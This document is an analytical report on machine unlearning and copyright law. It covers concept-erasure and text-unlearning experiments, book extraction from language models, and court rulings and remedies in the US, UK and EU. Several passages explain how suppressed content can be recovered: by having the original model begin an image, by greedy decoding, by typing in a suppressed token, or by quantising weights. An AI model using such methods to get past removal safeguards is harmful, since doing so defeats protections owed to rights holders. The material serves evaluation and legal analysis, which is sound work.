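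One test to tell them apart had the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 begin a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finish it. The original performed the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, which left a blurry, noisy image. The test covered ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table gives the share of finished pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, and the last column gives the same share for unrelated concepts. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw more of the concept, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO trains a model to withstand hostile prompts.

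| Method | Edited model alone | Original draws 5 steps | Original draws 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All six methods look successful when the model is given an ordinary prompt. But when given the start of a picture of the concept, the model edited with UCE completed it recognisably in 62.1% of cases, not far below the original model's 78.0%. UCE and both versions of ESD seem mostly to steer the model away from a concept it can still draw. Gradient ascent and task vectors did more lasting damage to the concept, but they also damaged unrelated ones.

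A method's ranking can depend on the test. STEREO was among the most resistant to hostile prompts, yet it completed a fifth of the pictures after ten borrowed steps. The task vector method resisted the same prompts fairly well, but it could still recognisably fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

A half-made picture of a dog already contains some information about dogs, so finishing it is easier than drawing one from nothing, and a generator trained without any dogs might sometimes manage it. Lu and colleagues did not train such a generator, so their figures can't show how much completion the retraining standard would allow. The figures do show large differences between methods that look alike when the tester only types the concept's name.

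### When the wording goes but the style stays

Copying scores can also miss part of what a copyright owner cares about. In June 2026, Scharrenberg and Sun, in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes an author's way of telling a story as well as the exact words. They translated passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, whose works are out of copyright, into English and modern Dutch. They trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to write these passages in response to prompts, then used NPO to make it forget roughly 130 of the 500 or so passages.

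Another language model, GPT-5-nano, compared each output with the original passage. It rated writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and setting from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). Before any training on the authors, the average style score was 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. After training, almost every score was close to 1. After NPO, exact copying of the forgotten passages fell to zero, but the scores for writing style and narrative voice fell only to between 0.25 and 0.35. Some outputs were still very similar to the originals, especially in their characters and settings.

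Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that a trace of the authors' style survived, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They gave the untrained model prompts about general themes, while the later models also got prompts that named characters and events from the passages, which would make any answer more similar to those passages. The untrained English model also scored 0.30 for style on the passages that were not due for removal, so a model can score in that range without any training on an author. They say that no measure returned to its starting level, but the equivalence results they present in support compare the unlearned models with the fully trained ones.

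A model trained only on the retained passages would have been a better comparison, because it might have learned some of the writers' styles legitimately from their other books in that set. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that the scores have no established legal meaning, and courts have their own tests for what counts as a copy. The study's more secure finding is that the copying score, even at zero, does not measure similarity in plot, character or voice.

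### Starting again from an unlearned model

The Korean experiment suggests that developers could make removal last by training a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the outputs of the model that unlearned the concept. The new model in that experiment learned to behave like the English-only model without gaining any of its hidden knowledge of Korean. Developers already use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

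In practice, a developer has no English-only model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new network relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning method had suppressed the ability poorly.

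Distilling into a completely new network costs a great deal, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. A higher α slowed relearning, but repairing the model took more computation.

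At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the computation that retraining required and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The tests used small models and pairs of abilities, such as Korean and English or multiplication and addition, that are easier to separate than dual-use knowledge.

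The team's test on WMDP was more realistic, but the results were less impressive. They used Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and tried seven ways of retraining it. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text equivalent to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

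Saving 20–40% of a training run won't persuade many developers to rebuild a large model after each complaint. The method makes more sense for a company that was going to distil its model anyway, because unlearning beforehand adds little computation. It would not satisfy an author who objects to any training on her books, because the text used for distillation doesn't have to be filtered and may include them again.

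## Is a model that can reproduce a protected work a copy of that work?

A music publisher that finds its lyrics in a chatbot's answers can ask the developer to block them. But if the model weights are themselves a copy of the lyrics, blocking the answers may not be enough, because only removal would get rid of the copy. Lemley and Cooper explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that under American law an unauthorised copy infringes on its face even if nobody ever looks at it. The developer may still have a defence such as fair use.

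If a model is a copy of a protected work, every duplicate of its weights would be a copy too. A company that runs a model on its own servers makes a limited number of duplicates, while the developer of an open-weight model gives one to everyone who downloads it. Lemley and Cooper see no good reason to treat open developers more harshly, but they think a strict reading of the law would have that result.

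The question also affects which courts can act. Copyright is national, so an English court generally can't rule on copying that took place in an American data centre. But if the model is a copy, downloading it in England brings a copy into the country.

American courts have mostly rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. They have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the particular works it has memorised. Two European courts gave opposite answers to that question a week apart in November 2025.

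### Extraction as evidence

Nobody can find a chapter of a novel by reading a model's weights, so the evidence for memorisation comes from extraction, which means prompting a model to reproduce its training data. Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in several of the American cases, and Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, were part of a team that gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 a short passage from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. The two texts matched by 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. The first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of pages of that novel.

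The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. The model named the main character and continued in a similar voice, but with different wording. Two earlier Llama models of about the same size had memorised much less of the Rowling and Orwell books. The answer therefore depends on the model and the work, and it is wrong to say in general that models do or don't store their training data.

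To test whether a model could find the right words by luck, the team measured how likely it was to generate passages from books it can't have memorised, such as sequels published after its training. The probabilities lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage that the model reproduces once in 1,000 attempts is at least ten trillion times as likely, so luck can't explain it.

A failed extraction proves less than a successful one because newer methods keep finding text that older ones missed. Testing is also slow. It took more than a year of processor time to test about 0.1% of Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated books.

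### Munich: song lyrics

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. With web search switched off, ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests for the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training text, only what they have learned from the whole dataset, and that the user who writes a prompt is responsible for the output.

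On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It compared the model's answers with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the model had memorised them, because the texts were too long and complex for it to have produced them by chance. The court treated the memorised lyrics as a copy even though the weights held them only as probabilities. European law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", which includes copies that people need a machine to perceive.

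OpenAI also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a training dataset. But it held that the exception does not cover lyrics stored in the finished model, because keeping a whole text is not analysis. The case is now on appeal.

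GEMA's second case in Munich was against Suno, an American company whose service generates finished songs. It concerned six songs, and the court ruled on 31 July 2026. Extraction is harder to measure in music because a listener can recognise a melody in another key or at another speed, even when hardly any notes match the original recording.

### London: photographs

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Its main remaining copyright argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

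Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" under the English statute. But an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some time contained a copy, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had. Training on the photographs had altered the weights without leaving the photographs in them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

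The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA could show the judges its lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, while Getty's argument did not depend on showing that the weights stored its pictures. The prompts differed too. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, note that Getty got its trademark to appear by imitating the exact grammar and structure of its own captions, whereas GEMA simply asked for a song's lyrics.

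Stability's former chief executive once boasted of compressing two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, which is too little to store all of them but enough overall to store some. In the concept-ablation tests on Stable Diffusion, eight prompts produced near-copies of training pictures in 60.1% of attempts. The owner of one of those pictures would have a much better case than Getty did that the model is a copy.

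### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is the EU's highest court for questions of this kind. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher says that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. Szpunar (2026), an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his view on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. It does not bind the judges, who will rule later.

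Szpunar advises the court not to answer the questions about training, which he considers hypothetical because nothing shows that Gemini was trained on Like Company's articles. He still discusses them, calling some of his views provisional. He argues that training on protected works "involves acts of reproduction", and within that argument he discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying that happens before and during training. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an academic analysis of the same case, also argues that training may involve reproduction under EU law.

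The Advocate General then concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits using protected works for training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). KIberblick reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that the developer needs lawful access, which excludes obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

Permission to train on a work doesn't by itself settle whether a model that has memorised the work is lawful. The text and data mining exception lets people keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and the Munich court held that it doesn't cover memorised lyrics. The CJEU would be rejecting a central part of that reasoning if it decided that the exception also covers what remains in a trained model. If it agreed with Munich, a developer could train lawfully and still end up with an unlawful model.

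The part of the opinion that matters most for Like Company concerns the answers Gemini gives after fetching articles from the web. Szpunar thinks such an answer can infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Unlearning would not help here, because the article comes from the web and need never have been in the model's weights.

### When does stored information become a copy?

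American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A hard disk with a novel on it qualifies. Scholars read "fixed" differently, and have taken three main positions on whether a model's weights also qualify.

Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann take the strictest position in their 2025 article *The Files Are in the Computer*. They say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. The chance of reconstructing it can be low, as long as it is too high to be a coincidence. In their view, a model that has memorised a work is legally a copy of it. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that a model's weights can be copies.

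Haviv and colleagues think that calling a model a copy because it can reproduce a work confuses a technical property with a legal one. Courts have treated PDF and MP3 files as copies because ordinary software can reliably turn them back into the work. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has holds just as much information, but it arguably isn't a copy. They argue that extracting a work from a model is more like forensic work than opening a file, because the person doing it often already has the text. For example, researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by feeding it other passages from the book. An engineer with enough skill and prior knowledge can sometimes rebuild a deleted file from a hard disk, and extraction tests can't distinguish that disk from one that still stores the file. Haviv and colleagues would therefore judge a model's outputs rather than its weights.

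They also draw a comparison with brain scans, from which researchers can reconstruct roughly what a person is looking at, though nobody would say that the brain contains a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison fails because a separate system, trained on other images, fills in the picture from the scan, whereas in extraction the model under test writes the text itself. A prompt affects whether anyone can see what a model has memorised, but it doesn't put 304 pages of *Harry Potter* into the model.

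The reply is convincing about what the weights contain, but it doesn't settle whether that should matter legally. Lemley and Cooper have some sympathy with the other side on the legal question. They would prefer a rule about outputs, but doubt that current American law provides one. They predict a test under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can get the work out with relatively little effort.

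Their reasoning depends on how much of the work the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types it in, so Word doesn't contain the play. A filing system does contain its documents, because it returns a whole document when given only the name. Llama 3.1 is close to the filing system for the first *Harry Potter* book, which it can reproduce from little input, and close to Word for *Sandman Slim*, where the user would have to supply nearly all the text.

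This differs from Cooper's earlier article with Grimmelmann. The later article accepts that text a model reproduces once in 1,000 attempts has been memorised, but says the model probably isn't a copy of it, because what the model holds is more like a set of ingredients than a finished dish. The ease test also fits both European results, although neither court reasoned that way. ChatGPT recited lyrics on request, whereas nobody showed the English judge an easy way to get Getty's photographs out of Stable Diffusion.

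Under this test, a model that isn't a copy today might become one next year without any change in its weights, because extraction methods improve. Lemley and Cooper also suggest that a court might treat a copy behind good output filters as too trivial to matter, though no court has yet done so. That argument would help little with an open-weight model, which people can run without the filters.

### One chance in a thousand

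Suppose that a model reproduces a certain passage of 50 tokens, about 38 words, in 95% of attempts. The developer applies an unlearning method, and the rate falls to 0.1%. If each attempt is independent, the probability that the passage appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage on each independent attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 95% after 2,995. A reader who wants the passage could get it more easily by borrowing the book, especially since prompting the model would mean recognising the right output among hundreds of wrong ones. A claimant's expert, however, can automate the attempts and compare every output with the book.

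Lemley and Cooper consider whether a model contains a protected passage that it reproduces only once in 1,000 attempts. The model did not store the other 999 answers in advance, or it would have to contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If it generated those answers on the spot, it seems odd to say that it had stored the thousandth. On the other hand, another 1,000 attempts would probably produce the same passage again, along with 999 new wrong answers that each had a chance of perhaps one in 100 million. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model should not be called a copy when extraction really does take thousands of attempts.

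The extraction rate assumes that the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A user who runs the model can instead have the program always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same answer on every run. Lemley and Cooper report that deterministic methods, including more thorough searches for the most probable text, can often recover works whose extraction rate is only 0.1%.

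The probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If they are all equal, a passage probability of 0.001 means that each token has a probability of 87.1%, the fiftieth root of 0.001, compared with 99.9% before unlearning. The passage is now 950 times less likely to be sampled, but a user who decodes greedily still gets all of it on the first attempt, because the correct token is still the most likely one at every step.

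Unlearning could also produce the same 0.1% by making one token very unlikely and leaving the other 49 almost certain. Greedy decoding would then fail at that token, but a user who typed it in would get the rest of the passage. A developer who reports only how often a passage appears in random sampling therefore hasn't shown that the passage is hard to extract.

### Applying the tests to an unlearned model

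Cooper and Grimmelmann would still consider the model in this example a copy, since a probability of 0.1% is far above coincidence. To satisfy them, the developer would have to make the passage about as unlikely as one from a book the model had never seen. Cooper's team measured probabilities of up to 10⁻¹⁶ for such unseen passages, which is an average of about 48% per token over 50 tokens. This test is close to the retraining standard, but its baseline is unseen sequels instead of a retrained model.

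Under the ease test, the result depends on which methods count as little effort. Typing a prompt does, and greedy decoding surely should. Rounding the weights to four bits is a harder case. In the quantisation experiment, it brought back much of the unlearned *Harry Potter* text. If rounding does not count as little effort, a model's weights might not be a copy when the developer publishes them, but become one when a user compresses them to run on a cheaper computer.

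A court that followed the Munich ruling might not need to draw that line. The judges inferred from the model's answers that the lyrics were in its weights. Unlearning would take away a claimant's simplest way to prove this, but if the text reappeared after the weights were rounded, that would be good evidence that the model had kept it. The evidence would be much weaker if the text returned only after further training on it.

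A developer who removes a work from a model's weights may be better off under English law. In an earlier case about copied PlayStation games, the High Court held that a memory chip is an infringing copy while it holds the game, even if only briefly. By analogy, a model might stop being an infringing copy once its weights no longer contain the work. Suppression would not be enough, because it leaves the work in the weights. The Getty judgment doesn't decide whether removal would be enough, because the judge found that Stable Diffusion had never stored the photographs.

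Haviv and colleagues would instead ask whether the same model's outputs are substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity lasts across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work. Under their approach, a model that passed these tests would raise no copyright problem, whatever an expert could extract from its weights. For text, this approach is the most favourable to suppression.

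Tests for memorisation can miss infringing images of characters. Haviv and colleagues point out that a generator can draw a recognisable Super Mario that matches no picture in its training data, and that such an image can still infringe. The tests all look for a particular training item, so they would find no match. They would also find no Disney drawing that was the source of the Mickey Mouse that CommonCanvas generates.

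## Does unlearning cure an infringement or satisfy a court?

A developer usually unlearns a novel long after downloading it and training on it. A court can make the developer pay for those past acts and can separately restrict its future conduct. Unlearning can't undo the past acts, so its legal value lies mostly in how it affects the payment and the restrictions.

### The completed-act argument

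Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that no later fix removes liability for unlawful copying. To test the strongest version of the opposing case, they assume that unlearning works perfectly. For any prompt x and output y,

P_unlearned(y | x) = P_retrained(y | x)

so the unlearned model behaves exactly like one trained from scratch without the disputed work. Many engineers assume that such a model must be lawful, a belief that Utsunomiya and colleagues call "output equivalence".

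They object that deleting the file, unlearning the work or adding a filter comes too late to undo an infringement. Copyright infringement doesn't depend on the copier's intentions, so an unlawful copy infringes as soon as it reaches the developer's disk. A thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence, but the theft still took place. Utsunomiya and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training, which repeatedly loads works into a computer's working memory. An American appeals court held in 1993 that loading software into memory makes a copy.

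Two authors who sued Apple in September 2025 argued that nothing the company later does with its library of training data can negate the initial copying from pirate sites, according to a running list of lawsuits by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three writers brought in 2024, Judge William Alsup wrote that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of liability for having pirated it, though it might affect the damages. If buying the book doesn't cure the infringement, removing its influence from a model through unlearning is unlikely to cure it either.

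The argument is less convincing about the unlearned model itself. Utsunomiya and colleagues say that the value of the copied works persists in the weights, so the developer keeps an unfair advantage. But if the unlearned model responds to every prompt as a model retrained without the works would, it performs no better than that model. The developer then keeps only what it gained earlier, such as revenue and a quicker launch, and perhaps a hidden head start in further training, like the one in the Korean-language experiment. Unlearning in practice is much less complete, so more of the advantage may survive.

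### Was the training unlawful to begin with?

Unlearning has nothing to cure unless the developer infringed at t = 0. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unauthorised training infringes, but in the United States, whether it does depends on fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market. The table draws on summaries by Lemley and Cooper and by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026).

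| Case | What the defendant did | Ruling on fair use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Trained Claude on books and built a library that included pirated copies | Training was fair, but the pirated library was not | Settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Trained Llama on books | Fair, since the authors gave too little evidence of market harm | Trial scheduled on other issues |
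| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Trained a legal search engine on a rival's summaries | Not fair | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |

Meta's victory was narrow. According to Contreras, the judge thought that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering on the other side. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that defends OpenAI, saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly "transformative", meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose, which favours fair use. The firm also noted sharp disagreements on other issues.

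Utsunomiya and colleagues cite these cases selectively. They cite *Bartz* for its ruling on pirated books but don't mention that the same order found the training to be fair use. They also cite a 2023 decision in the Ross case as establishing that copying to build a competing product is not fair use, but that decision left the question open, and the judge ruled against Ross only in February 2025.

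The appeal has since strengthened their position. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Ross's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions, each with four to six passages from court opinions as answers, and Ross trained its search engine on these questions and answers. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

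Ross lost even though its search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which Thomson Reuters doesn't own, and was not designed to show users any headnotes. Unlearning the headnotes would have changed the outputs little and would not have undone the copying.

Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training. Its reach is uncertain. The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, welcomed the decision in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI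 Defendants Worried*, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If that reading is right, the ruling conflicts with *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where both judges refused to count lost training-licence fees as a relevant harm. The appeals court's decisions bind federal trial courts in Delaware but not in California or New York. By December 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 65 American copyright suits against AI companies, including 3 in Delaware, 31 in northern California and 21 in the New York district that includes Manhattan.

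The completed-act argument is therefore strong for pirated files and weaker for books that a developer bought and scanned. It also overlooks that suppressing outputs may support a defendant's claim that the training was fair use, which would leave no infringement to cure. Judge Alsup noted in *Bartz* that Anthropic had filters to stop infringing text from reaching users, and that the plaintiffs would have had a different case if it had reached them. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' expert could get Llama to reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of their books. Neither judge had to decide whether a safeguard added after a complaint would count the same way.

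### Unlearning as a compliance tool

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful about unlearning. They identify six duties in the EU's AI Act that unlearning might help meet, including correcting bias, removing the effects of poisoned data and complying with copyright law. They count a method as unlearning only if it changes the model's weights, so their argument doesn't cover output filters.

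The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. If a developer trains on a work despite an opt-out, Marino and colleagues assume that unlearning doesn't cure the violation, since it happened when the developer used the work. They ask EU lawmakers to confirm this. They do see a use for unlearning in preventing further violations, when a model reproduces the work in its answers.

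The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both conclude that unlearning can't undo unlawful training, although Utsunomiya and colleagues present the earlier paper as a contrast to their own. The papers differ mainly on how much unlearning helps afterwards. Marino and colleagues want lawmakers to explicitly endorse it as a way to comply, while Utsunomiya and colleagues want developers to prove the origin of their data before training begins.

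Marino and colleagues also list reasons for caution. For example, it is hard to tell whether a given output comes from a protected work or from generalisation. They suggest judging success by how likely the model is to output something sufficiently similar to the work. Someone also has to verify opt-outs, or people could damage a model by demanding the removal of works they don't own.

### Damages and injunctions

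An American court can award a copyright owner either actual losses and the infringer's profits, or "statutory damages" within a range set by law. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 1,000 eligible books, that is between $750,000 and $30 million, or up to $150 million for wilful infringement. Unlearning the books would not change the number of works infringed. It might persuade a court to choose a lower figure within the range, as Judge Alsup suggested a later purchase could. It is little evidence of whether the original copying was wilful, because that depends on what the developer knew at the time.

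Unlearning has a more natural role in complying with an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a court forbids a company from distributing pictures of Darth Vader, the company could comply by using unlearning, a filter or both. The choice needn't matter to the judge as long as the company stops distributing the pictures.

A developer might unlearn a work during a lawsuit and argue that an injunction is no longer necessary. Because a defendant could resume the conduct once the case ends, American courts generally require a defendant who has stopped voluntarily to show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to start again. That would be difficult for the developer of an open-weight model if ordinary rounding of its weights brings the text back, as it did with the *Harry Potter* novels.

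In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that settled part of the music publishers' case against Anthropic. Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to future models. If the publishers found the guardrails failing, they could notify Anthropic, which would investigate. The agreement covered the suppression of lyrics in outputs and left the dispute over training open. In March, the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued, partly because the publishers had not shown that money couldn't compensate them.

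### Orders to destroy files or models

American copyright law also lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. A court could order the destruction of a model's weights if it regards them as a copy of a protected work. It could also consider doing so if it regards the model only as a means of making infringing copies.

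The word "may" in the statute gives judges discretion, and "other reasonable disposition" could leave room for an alternative to destruction, such as unlearning. Destroying a model to remove one novel would also destroy what it had learned from millions of other works. But Bogen and colleagues warn judges considering unlearning as a remedy to account for its practical limits and possible damage to unrelated content. A judge who orders a company to make its model unlearn a character would also have to specify how to verify that it has.

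The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not to destroy, retrain or alter Claude. This fits the earlier ruling, which had found that the training was fair use but the pirated library was not. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them, except where the law required it to preserve them. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills dates the court's approval to July 2026. The settlement covered only past conduct and did not release claims over infringing outputs, so an author who finds her book in Claude's answers could still sue.

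The main American precedents for ordering a company to delete a model come from consumer protection rather than copyright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the photos and any facial-recognition models it had developed wholly or partly with them. In 2022, the FTC obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company has to give up what it gained from the data.

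The Everalbum order covered any model that the company had developed partly with the photos, so the company would have to delete even a model that had unlearned them. It could keep a new model trained without the photos. Because the order concerned how the company made a model, no test of the model's outputs could show compliance.

Utsunomiya and colleagues cite Everalbum to show that an effective remedy can include deleting the model itself. If companies had to delete only the source files, they argue, taking data without permission would make business sense. The concern is reasonable, but Everalbum is a limited precedent because the company agreed to the order, the FTC was enforcing a different law, and a facial-recognition model for one app is much easier to replace than a general-purpose language model.

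An older copyright case that they cite suggests a partial remedy. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), the makers of a film had copied from a play. The Supreme Court let the playwrights have a fifth of the film's profits, because the actors, the director and others had contributed the rest. A court that followed this approach with a language model could award a share of the earnings instead of ordering the whole model destroyed. It would have to estimate how much one set of books had added to those earnings, which is hard.

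Utsunomiya and colleagues also suggest an engineering alternative to unlearning. Developers would save copies of the weights often during training. If they found an unauthorised source, they would return to the last copy saved before the model was trained on it and resume training on clean data. This is the same idea as slicing in SISA, and it saves little retraining if the source appeared early. By their argument, it wouldn't cure the original copying either, though it would produce a model that contained nothing learned from the source.

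### What a retrained model can prove

A developer may also use unlearning as evidence in a lawsuit. If accused of copying a picture, it could retrain its model without the claimant's work, show that a similar picture still appears, and argue that the original model would have produced the same output anyway. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect".

The main problem is that the developer may not have removed everything that came from the work. For example, CommonCanvas learned what Mickey Mouse looks like from holiday photographs, so the Mickey it generates is not an independent creation. Some of the remaining pictures may have taught the model the character's appearance even if they are fair uses.

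The opposite result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the original model produces a picture like the claimant's in 30% of attempts, and a model retrained without her work does so in 20%. Her work might explain the difference, but two models trained on the same data can also differ in what they produce. To separate the two explanations, an expert would need to train several models with the work and several without it, which is rarely affordable for a large model. The expert would also have to decide which outputs count as similar, and there is no agreed technical measure of similarity.

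Approximating retraining with unlearning takes less compute but produces less accurate evidence. In the MUSE results for the *Harry Potter* novels, the model unlearned with NPO copied less than the retrained one. An expert who used the unlearned model to stand in for one never trained on the novels would therefore attribute too much of the original model's copying score to them.

### The EU code and reasonable best efforts

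In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to respect opt-outs, avoid pirate sites when collecting data from the web, and give copyright owners a way to complain. They also agree to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, which is less demanding than a guarantee that this will never happen. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation.

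The chapter doesn't prescribe a type of safeguard. A company that runs its own chatbot could rely on a filter. But the commitment also covers models supplied to others, who may not keep the filter, and in that case changing the weights may be more useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Bogen and colleagues propose a similar standard of "reasonable best efforts". A regulator might expect a company to remove particular training data and suppress related outputs. If the company took reasonable steps, the regulator would not seek massive fines just because the model still sometimes produced something close to the removed material. How much effort is reasonable would depend on the area of law.

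The EU's highest court has set a precedent for accepting imperfect suppression. In its 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, it asked Google for measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people from reaching the disputed links. For language models, Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to consider how hard it is to extract the suppressed information, including when testers deliberately try to.

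A reasonable-efforts standard works better for regulators than for American copyright suits. A regulator can judge a company's process, but careful conduct alone is not a defence to infringement. It could still affect damages or the terms of an injunction. The standard also needs a minimum test, since a company could follow a sensible-looking procedure without checking whether the removed text returns when the model's weights are rounded.

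### Licences that promise removal

Copyright owners and developers can also decide by contract what counts as removal. Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that contracts can restrict training even where copyright law allows it. For example, a developer that trains a commercial model on data licensed only for research could be liable for breaking the licence. A developer can also promise in a contract to remove a work later.

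In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) reports that Chris Castle of the site MusicTechPolicy calls the offer to remove songs from a model practically fiction. Castle warns that a promise to leave works out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them. In August 2026 he launched an online collection of research on unlearning, partly to help musicians check companies' claims. Houghton advises musicians never to give up advance permission or payment for a promise of later deletion.

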